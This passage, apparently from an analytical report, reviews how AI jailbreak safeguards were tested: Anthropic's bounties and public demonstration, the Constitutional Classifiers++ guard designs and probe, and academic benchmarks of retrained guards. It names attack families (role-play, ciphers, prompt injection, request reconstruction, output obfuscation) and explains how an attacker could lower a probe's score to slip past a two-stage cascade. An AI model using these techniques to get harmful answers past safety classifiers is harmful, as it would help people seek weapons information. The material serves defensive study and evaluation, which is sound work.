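The 4.4% figure came from grading complete answers. When the researchers cut off each blocked answer where the output guard would have stopped it, harmful material had already appeared in 1.17% of all attempts.

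### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added safeguards. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automated grader showed participants whether an answer had enough detail to pass. Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged all week so that participants could search the same system for weaknesses. On 5 February it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

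Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh. One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another team's jailbreak was a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions and a prompt containing parts of the answer for the last one. The other two teams passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

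Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who got past the guards on the first question, so the count appears to leave out anyone who tried that question and failed.

The hours are uncertain too. The Decoder (2025) quotes a 9 February post by Jan Leike of Anthropic, who gave the same totals of about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages. At that point one person had passed all eight levels, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The final total of hours may therefore leave out some of the work done at the end, when the universal jailbreak appeared.

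Each winner spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. A method that worked on earlier questions didn't make the later ones easy. Participants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attacker outside the demonstration would have no such grader and would have to try the instructions to find out whether they were right.

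The pass marks also varied, from 42% of the unguarded model's average score on question six to 91% on question two, with an average of about 65%. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers scored lower on average than the unguarded model's. The gap probably exaggerates how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers, since participants usually moved on as soon as they passed.

The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question four. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the results of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, so these errors are unlikely to have changed the list of winners.

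The most successful strategies used role-play, innocent substitutes for harmful words, ciphers and encodings to get past the output guard, and prompt injection, which slips new instructions to the model inside other text. Anthropic doesn't say which of these the universal jailbreak used.

### Whether the second result shows displacement

Participants tried encodings and role-play against the prototype but found no universal jailbreak. Both methods were among the best strategies against the retrained guards. Attackers might have switched to them because retraining had blocked other methods, but the guards were only one of many differences between the two rounds.

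| | Prototype bounty, 2024 | Demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic | Retrained to refuse far less |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Feedback | Usually one round before a retry | Repeated, from an automated grader |
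| Pass mark, as a share of the unguarded average | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

Some of these differences made the demonstration harder for participants. Its pass mark was above 50% on seven of the eight questions, and they had a week rather than two months. Other differences made it easier. Participants had fewer questions to answer, all on one subject, and could use the grader's feedback to keep adjusting a failed attempt. The guards they faced also had to let through far more ordinary traffic than the prototype did.

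Chance could explain much of the difference in results. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the probability of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. Replacing the 3,000 hours with the paper's mean estimate of 4,720 lowers the probability to 28%, and also counting the borderline case as a second universal jailbreak lowers it to 8%. The prototype may well have been harder to break, but one or two successes are too few to establish that.

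Anthropic's accounts don't give the share of attempts that used each attack family, so they can't show whether attackers shifted their effort. They also report no rerun of the winning February jailbreaks against the prototype, which would help show whether the retraining had opened the gap. The results so far fit a simpler explanation than displacement, which is that participants had better feedback and faced less strict guards.

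Anthropic didn't update the guards during the demonstration, so the results also can't show how long the winning jailbreaks would have lasted in normal use, when the company could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the guards and patch any jailbreaks they found.

### The May 2025 bounty and the "last-generation" system

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced another bounty, on an updated version of its guards protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top reward was $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. HackerOne again helped run the bounty, which was by invitation. Participants from the 2024 round were already taking part, and new researchers could apply. It ran until 18 May. On 22 May, participants moved to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that day with the guards in place.

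The guards were part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections Anthropic requires for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Before the release, Anthropic tested both the prototype and the new guards against attacks from the prototype bounty, using only those that could draw out at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new guards blocked 98.3%.

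This test used the same attacks on both versions, unlike a comparison of the two earlier bounties, but the attacks were all old. The February jailbreaks would have been useful too, because they had beaten a more recent version, but Anthropic reports no separate result for them.

The safeguards report says that bounty participants and other red-teamers found several methods of extracting harmful information. In most cases the answers were much lower in quality than an unguarded model's, although this varied. Anthropic says it identified effective fixes for all the weaknesses these methods revealed.

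Anthropic also tested how much one jailbreak, developed by an expert red-teamer, would help a novice. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience tried to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak automatically. The jailbreak group's plans were no better than the internet group's, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

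Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. It planned to fix many of them by adjusting its classifiers, often within one to ten days, and allowed weeks or months for weaknesses that needed a new design. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than about 10% to 20% of days. It based this forecast on its testing and had no record of live patches to support it.

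The May findings probably reappear in the later comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, who counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in what they call the "last-generation" system. They don't name the bounty, but the details match. The system had separate input and output guards, protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was tested in a series of bounties with top rewards starting at $25,000. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that the bounty before the Opus 4 release tested the new guards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next system in the comparison protected Opus 4, the model the bounty's participants moved to. The February demonstration is a poor match because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered smaller prizes.

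It is less clear whether all 13 came from the May round. The count covers 695,000 queries, which is a lot for a bounty that Anthropic announced and closed in the same month, even with some participants starting early. Anthropic reported only "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" at the time, whereas four of the 13 got answers to all eight target questions. The later count may include submissions that Anthropic had not assessed by then, or further testing of the same guards.

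Anthropic's later summary of its first-generation classifiers mentions only one universal jailbreak from a bounty, which matches the February result. The four jailbreaks were found against different guards and a different model, with far more queries, so the increase from one to four doesn't show that attackers were getting better at beating the same defence.

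## Four classifier systems attacked in turn: Constitutional Classifiers++

In 2025, bounty participants beat Anthropic's separate input and output guards, which were limited because neither one read the prompt and the answer together. By the end of that year, the company had built three successors and paid outsiders to attack each one. Attackers broke all three. They needed more queries per break than before, but there were so few breaks that chance and changes to the bounty could explain much of the difference.

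### Two weaknesses in separate guards

Cunningham and colleagues call the two kinds of attack that the separate guards missed reconstruction and output obfuscation. Reconstruction scatters a harmful request through a long text for the model to put back together, so no single passage looks dangerous to the input guard. Output obfuscation disguises the answer to get it past the output guard. Attackers could combine the two and beat both guards.

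Retraining can teach an output guard to recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, which look odd whatever the question was. But if the prompt sets up innocent names for dangerous chemicals, the disguised answer might match, word for word, an answer to a harmless question. A guard that reads only the answer has to give both the same score, so it either lets the harmful one through or blocks the harmless one. More training examples can't fix this, because the information that distinguishes the two answers is in the prompt.

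These disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate science test, under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

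Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak, found by testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the guards did not detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one exploit. The post doesn't name the new design, but its reasoning matches the argument for a guard that reads both sides of a conversation.

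### One guard for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues call this guard an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone and can block it. If the prompt passes, the guard checks each new batch of words together with the prompt as the model writes, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

Reconstruction attacks often become visible in the model's answer. The model has to reassemble the scattered pieces there, and the result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input guards to block. The researchers therefore did no special training and simply ran their ordinary input guard on the answers too.

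That makes the exchange guard an unusually clean test of a change in design, except that it was also a larger model than the old output guard. Anthropic built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and running it took 50% more compute than running the two old guards. Some of any improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than from the extra information it received.

### A cheap first stage

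To reduce computing costs, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier scores every exchange but never blocks anything. When the score crosses a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to the large classifier, which blocks it or lets it through. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can raise many of them without annoying users.

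The first stage sent about 10% of traffic on to the second. The small guard uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so for every 100 exchanges, the first stage uses about as much compute as 33 runs of the large guard, and the second stage adds ten runs. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the compute. The whole system, with newer underlying models and other savings, used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange guard.

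A cascade like this gives up some of the protection people expect from two layers. With separate input and output guards, an attack has to beat both. In a cascade, it has to beat only one, because the answer reaches the user if the first guard fails to escalate the exchange or if the second guard clears it. Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the first guard fails to escalate, m₂ the share that the second guard would clear if it read them all, and J the share that both miss. Then:

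Share of attacks that get through = m₁ + m₂ − J

If the first guard fails to escalate 3% of attacks, the second would clear 5%, and 1% appear in both groups, the cascade lets 7% through. If either guard could block on its own, only 1% would get through, but the first guard would also block a tenth of ordinary traffic. For given miss rates, a cascade does better when its stages miss the same attacks, contrary to the usual advice about diversity.

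Anthropic kept m₁ low by setting the first threshold so that the small guard escalated the vast majority of attacks in the company's internal collections. A new kind of attack could still score below that threshold and never reach the large guard.

### A probe on the model's activations

The last system replaces the small guard with a linear probe. As the protected model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

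z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The score z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a score of zero means even odds.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads all of Gemma's layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

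Training the probe is harder than running it. The training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange often opens with harmless text. A probe that learned to score every token in it as harmful would raise false alarms on innocent conversations that start the same way. The researchers made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the error at each token t by its averaged score:

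wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

With τ set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −3. The probe therefore incurs very little penalty for low scores on the opening of a harmful exchange, as long as it scores the dangerous part highly, but a large one for a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. On stored jailbreaks, the probe did best with both changes and access to every layer, which cut attack success to about 1.4%. It almost matched a separate guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

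Anthropic had reported earlier that a probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade and cut its cost more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The final system goes a step further and lets the probe influence the decision to block. While the probe's score stays low, the answer continues and no other guard reads it. Once the score crosses a threshold, a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

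z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard)

If the combined score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange. In a shadow deployment, the system scored a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one for every 110 escalated.

Averaging the two scores can work better than using either the guard or the probe alone because they raise different false alarms. A harmless chemistry question that gets a high score from the guard may get a low one from the probe, so Anthropic can set the combined threshold lower without refusing more ordinary users. But an attacker who lowers the probe's score makes the exchange less likely to go to the guard, and also pulls down the average if it does. Suppose the system blocks at a combined score of 1, the guard gives an exchange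 3, and the probe gives it −2, which is just enough to escalate it. The combined score is 0.25, so the answer goes through even though the guard alone would have blocked it.

### Bounty results for the four systems

Participants in each round tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

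| | Separate guards | Exchange guard | Two-stage cascade | Probe and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |
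| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery time reported by participants | 27 hours, average of those four | 100 hours for that one | 33 hours, average of all five | 30 hours for the only one |
| Computing cost, relative to separate guards | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Refusals of live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The counts of zero universal jailbreaks depend on a stricter definition than the one Cunningham and colleagues give early in the paper, which is a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. By that earlier definition, all 21 high-risk vulnerabilities would qualify, including the one in the last system. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in that system holds only if the attack has to answer all eight questions. The required detail also differs between systems. For the last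 one, the paper reports that no attack answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, but for the cascade it reports only that none did so with a "similar" level of detail, which could be a harder standard for an attack to meet.

The intervals overlap heavily, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the first and last systems about 15% of the time. The interval for the last system's break rate as a percentage of the first's runs from under 1% to about 180%, so the data are compatible with either a huge improvement or a system that is easier to break. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level if the last system had been broken only once in about 300,000 queries, 50% more than it received.

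Pooling the three later systems, which all read prompts and answers together, gives a stronger result. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the separate guards, there would be about a 4.5% chance of their having eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities. This is the best statistical evidence in the series that reading the whole exchange helped, but it is modest because the systems were grouped after the results were known and one participant may have found several related breaks.

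The last system's compute savings are much clearer than its security gains. It uses less than a twentieth of the compute that the separate guards need, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4 if it protected that model. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the original classifiers' rate of 0.38%. Measured from the separate guards in this comparison, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. The last system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade did, and stricter settings may have made it harder to break. But the two refusal rates come from different models and different weeks, so we can't tell from them whether its settings were stricter.

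### What else changed between rounds

Anthropic revised the bounty before the cascade round and kept the new terms for the last system. Participants previously had a limited allowance of credits, but under the new terms their queries were free. People probably send more queries when they are free, which lowers the number of breaks per query even if the guards are no stronger. The last system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or about 114 an hour, so participants probably automated many of them.

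Other revisions should have made breaks more likely. Anthropic gave participants sample questions with the grading rubrics and raised the top reward. An answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail increased the payment by 5%. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants then had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six questions, although it would still have counted as high-risk.

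Only neighbouring systems were attacked under the same conditions, and comparing them gives weak evidence about which is more secure. If the separate guards and the exchange guard were equally hard to break, the exchange guard would have had two or fewer of their 15 combined breaks about 25% of the time. For the cascade and the last system, the figure is 51%, so the results give almost no reason to think that adding the probe made the system more secure. The probe's main purpose was to reduce compute, which it did about eightfold with no visible loss of security.

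The exchange guard was the hardest system to break by average discovery time, although the last system had the fewest breaks per query. One of the exchange guard's two breaks took 100 hours. The other took at most 30, because the paper gives the last system's 30 hours as the longest time to a first break. The exchange guard's average was therefore between 50 and 65 hours, compared with 33 for the cascade and 30 for the last system. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because there were only two breaks of the exchange guard, five of the cascade and one of the last system.

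The protected model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because the guards had provided most of the protection in earlier tests. That is a good reason to discount differences in how often the models refuse, but a successful attack also requires the model to understand a disguised request and write a correct answer in disguise. A more capable model is probably better at both. If so, the exchange guard was tested under harder conditions, and the figures understate its advantage over the separate guards.

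The paper doesn't show how attackers changed their methods after each redesign, because it doesn't divide the 21 vulnerabilities by attack family or report how well the successful attacks on one system worked against the next. The later breaks could be new versions of reconstruction and obfuscation, or something else.

### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that the bounty missed. The red-teamers needed substantial effort and automated tools to find them.

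In an alternative abstract for the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade itself as the production-grade system and rely heavily on the bounty result. They report that in more than 560,000 queries, no attack drew answers to all eight questions at a level of detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This describes the bounty accurately, but people with better tools could break the system.

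The final version makes the same claim for the probe and guard, based on about a third as many queries. This is good evidence that ordinary bounty participants will find the system difficult to break, but much weaker evidence about experts. Anthropic has given government testers detailed documentation and direct access to its classifiers' scores, which let them see whether a failed attack was getting closer to working. Automated attacks have also improved since the bounty. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported one that beat Constitutional Classifiers.

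### Whether the probe and the guard miss the same attacks

Adding the probe should help most if it catches attacks that the guard misses. To check whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was never used to train the classifiers. They set each guard to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests.

Constitutional Classifiers++ compared the guards using Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the exchanges by each guard's score and measures how closely the two orders agree. The probe agreed less with the Haiku 4.5 guard than a smaller text-reading guard did. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 guard lowered attack success well below the level with either alone. Combining the two text-reading guards helped only modestly, even though that pair costs more to run.

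The second result is more useful, because rank correlation is a poor measure of joint failures. Two guards could give their lowest scores to the same 100 attacks out of 7,000, miss only those, and rank the other 6,900 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would be only about 0.04, but their dependence ratio would be 70, the highest possible at that miss rate. The drop in attack success rules out this extreme case for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard, because averaging their scores could not have caught attacks that both scored very low.

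The size of the drop is less certain. The researchers chose the weights for each pair to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used to report the result, which makes every combination look better than it is. For the probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard, equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect on that pair is probably small. Keeping some red-teamers out of the training data is sensible, but it doesn't keep out their methods, because two people in the same bounty may well have used the same attack family. The probe was also trained on labels from another Anthropic classifier, so it may have picked up some of that classifier's blind spots.

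The researchers also limited the stored exchanges to 20,000 tokens, which makes them a poor test of attacks that hide a request in a very long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such attacks on probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. A probe that used a running average, as Anthropic's does, missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 13.6% of harmless long coding prompts. Anthropic trained its probe differently, so it may perform better.

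Google's results also depended heavily on the choice of attacks. The probe that the team selected missed 2.4% of attacks made with published jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a guard, missed 8.7%. The team then had another model rewrite harmful requests as stories, with only one attempt per request and no feedback from either guard. The probe missed 42.5% of these, and Flash missed 20.7%.

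Given these separate miss rates, the share of rewritten requests that both guards missed could be anywhere from zero to 20.7%, or 8.8% if their errors were independent. When a cascade of the two sent about 8% of requests to Flash, it had a lower overall error rate than either guard alone, though the margins of error were wide. Even so, Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

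Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The simple probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked is a counterexample. All 300 of their adapted prompts got past it, and even the highest score was well below the blocking threshold.

They also attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete pipelines, and no pair stopped more attacks than its better member alone. When they combined the probe with a system prompt that encouraged refusals, 76% of attacks succeeded, compared with 73% against the probe alone. Anthropic's guards are far stronger, so these success rates don't apply to them. The results still show why a low correlation on stored attacks can't establish that two guards will fail separately once someone searches for a prompt that beats both.

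Anthropic's last bounty did test the combined system under that kind of pressure, and participants found one high-risk vulnerability. It isn't clear from the published results whether the probe failed to escalate the exchanges to the guard, or escalated them but the combined score was still too low. Anthropic would need to lower the escalation threshold or retrain the probe in the first case, and use a better guard or different weights in the second.

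## Laboratory tests of guards retrained on known jailbreaks

Anthropic changed its guards, questions and rewards between bounties, so it is hard to tell what effect each change had. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same attacks on a guard before and after retraining, changing nothing else. Since 2024 they have repeatedly shown that a retrained guard stops most of the attacks it was retrained on. Results on unfamiliar attack families vary much more, and the few teams that developed new attacks against their finished defences found weaknesses that testing with stored attacks had not revealed.

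### RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues released the first benchmark of patching, RapidResponseBench, in November 2024. Attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release, so they proposed measuring how well a developer can respond to a jailbreak after seeing it.

The benchmark uses six published jailbreak strategies, including Cipher, which encodes the request, and Crescendo, which builds up to it over a conversation. For each strategy, the researchers made one set of attacks for the defender to learn from and two for testing. One test set uses the version of the strategy the defender learned from, and the other uses an unseen variant, such as a different cipher. Each set covers 100 harmful requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so a guard can't pass by memorising topics.

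The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Each was protected by Llama Guard 2, an open guard from Meta, which read only the user's input. A language model wrote imitations of the observed attacks, and the researchers compared five ways of using these imitations.

| Method | How it adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Trains the guard on the look-alikes | Largest cut in attack success on both tests |
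| Pattern rules | A language model writes text patterns to block | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Lost less on variants than the pattern rules did |
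| Defensive prompt | Adds protective text to every user's prompt | Sometimes did better on variants than on familiar attacks |

Retraining the guard on one example of each strategy cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on variants. That left 0.4% of the original success rate on familiar attacks and 6.4% on variants, or 16 times as much. Pattern rules based on a single example per strategy cut success on familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but testing on variants is still necessary because a rule that matches the wording of one attack can easily miss the next.

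Across both tests, average attack success against the retrained guard fell from about 12% with no look-alikes to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. When the researchers used fewer look-alikes, they repeated attacks to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than volume. Using a better model to write the look-alikes helped less reliably. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the remaining attack success by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

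The retrained guard refused only slightly more WildChat requests than before. The increase may have been small partly because the training data included harmless WildChat requests, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on. Its false alarm rate on other traffic could be higher.

A guard could do very well on this benchmark and still be easy to break. Peng and colleagues gave the guard an example from every attack family in the test, prepared the test attacks in advance, and didn't search for prompts that beat the retrained guard. They warn that attackers who know how a developer patches may be able to design attacks that get around the method. They also used no output guard, so the results can't show whether attackers would start targeting one.

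### Threats that appear after a patch

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks after a developer trains a guard, so another way to test a patch is to measure how many later jailbreaks it misses. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month, without further updates, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

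Retraining every week kept the detector up to date, even without human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers added them to the training set as if every label were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, which was about as good as retraining with human labels. It worked because general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector usually labelled new ones correctly.

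This process fails against a completely new kind of attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that tests whether suspicious text makes a model answer other harmful questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, more than the weekly detector, but caught some machine-made attacks that the weekly detector had missed.

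The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. People wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 to get past chatbots' own refusals, and many shared them openly. The results therefore show how fast attacks change when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Attacks would probably change faster if people were trying to evade it.

Ming and colleagues updated Sangfor's commercial guard six times between April and June 2026, each time for one new threat. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques and three were harmful subjects that the guard had not covered. They tested every version on all six threats, so each threat served as a held-out test until the guard was updated for it.

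They report F1 scores, which count both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught attacks / (2 × caught attacks + missed attacks + false alarms)

The table gives the scores as percentages, with 100 meaning no mistakes.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | Final guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
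| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Updates for other threats helped a little. The guard's score for mathematical notation rose by 10.7 points over five updates aimed at other threats, then by 28.3 points after the update aimed at mathematical notation. The guard also kept its earlier gains, because Sangfor retrained it each time from the same base model on all the data collected so far. Patching one threat did not appear to leave the guard generally weaker against the others.

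The one setback came in the fifth round, when the researchers added a second stage of training that concentrated on the guard's remaining mistakes. This improved the guard's score on every threat it had trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical notation, which it had not yet seen, from 73.2 to 68.7. In the first round, the same kind of extra training had slightly improved the score on an unseen threat. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a developer who tested only known threats would have missed the fifth-round drop.

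An F1 score also doesn't distinguish between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. The original guard already caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. After its own update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless role-play. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, so the patch would have made little difference to an attacker using role-play.

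The test prompts came mostly from customer traffic collected before the relevant update. Ming and colleagues also reproduced three published attacks, one for each jailbreak technique, and the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on them without having trained on them. This shows that the guard learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's data, but the attacks belonged to families represented in its training data.

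### Leaving out whole attack families

Some defences do almost as well on jailbreak families they have never seen. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales some of the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. It rejected an average of 96.6% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests and two jailbreak families, and 96.4% when trained on plain harmful requests alone. Training on either jailbreak family by itself gave rejection rates of 97% to 98%, with slightly more unnecessary refusals.

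This could mean that the defence learned to recognise harmful intent however it is disguised. But if adding examples of jailbreaks doesn't improve a defence's score, the stored attacks may be too easy to show how much those examples help.

In a harder test, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026, *DARWIN*) trained a guard against an automated attacker that kept collecting and inventing new strategies. The guard started as Qwen3Guard, an open model from Alibaba, and went through 20 rounds of training while the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200. In each round, the attacker disguised requests in up to 20 ways, looking for one that the current guard would misjudge.

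Only 50 of the 500 training examples in each round were harmful. Like Sangfor's system, the attacker also disguised harmless requests. When the researchers left these out, the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that got through fell from 80% to 59%.

The final test applied 30 strategies to 100 new harmful requests. The strategies came from families absent from the training of both the attacker and the guard. The guard from the 50-strategy stage classified 54% of the resulting prompts as safe, and the final guard classified 26% as safe. A guard trained only on the original 50 strategies let through 49%, and one trained against a collection that grew without taking account of the guard's responses let through 38%. Adding variety and adapting attacks to the guard's responses therefore each contributed about half of the improvement over the fixed collection.

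Even so, 26% is a high rate when an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance, an attacker with five attempts would get at least one past the guard 78% of the time (1 − 0.74^5). At the earlier rate of 54%, it would be 98%. Attempts on the same request are not independent, so retrying would help less than this. On the other hand, a real attacker would adapt prompts to the guard, which Qi and colleagues did not do with the held-out prompts.

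### Guards trained against evolving attackers

A guard trained against one attacker may overfit to that attacker's methods. Qi and colleagues used a new attacker to test two earlier systems, LSA and MAGIC, which had trained language models to refuse harmful requests by pitting them against an evolving attacker. The new attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests across the four released models it was tested on, using at most 60 queries per request. Against the weakest model, it needed fewer than three queries on average.

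The researchers also tested their guard against every saved version of their own attacker, which is a less independent test. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, so training did not simply cycle between old weaknesses. But later attackers also did better against earlier guards. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, so a developer who stopped updating the guard at that stage would soon have had little protection.

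Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained four attackers and four guards together to keep the two sides from settling into a fixed pattern. From time to time, they replaced the weakest with altered copies or combinations of the stronger ones. They warn that a guard's training score can keep rising after its attackers have stopped improving, so they also judged progress on attacks from outside the training.

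Most of the study concerns hidden weaknesses in computer code, but the researchers also used the method to train a jailbreak guard. On WildGuardTest, a public test set with 1,725 items, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time without a guard and 4.6% with the new guard. The rate was 8.9% with WildGuard, an existing guard of about the same size, and 8.2% with a guard trained against a single attacker. On a set of safe prompts, the refusal rate was 2.1% without a guard and 3.8% with the new one.

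The training therefore taught the guard more than how to beat familiar attackers. However, the test prompts were fixed, and nobody had written them to target this guard. Another result gives a rough idea of what a more capable attacker could do. The attackers trained against the new guards also got better at beating WildGuard, and their success rate against it rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The new guard let through 9.3% of the same prompts.

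The code experiments show that much of a detector's gain can disappear on applications it wasn't trained on. The detector judged whether a change to a program contained a hidden weakness, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. It reached 87.0% on the application used in training and 64.8% on four others. On those four, it was still 5.5 points more accurate than a detector given ordinary training on examples, but it had lost most of its advantage.

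### Attacking the finished defence

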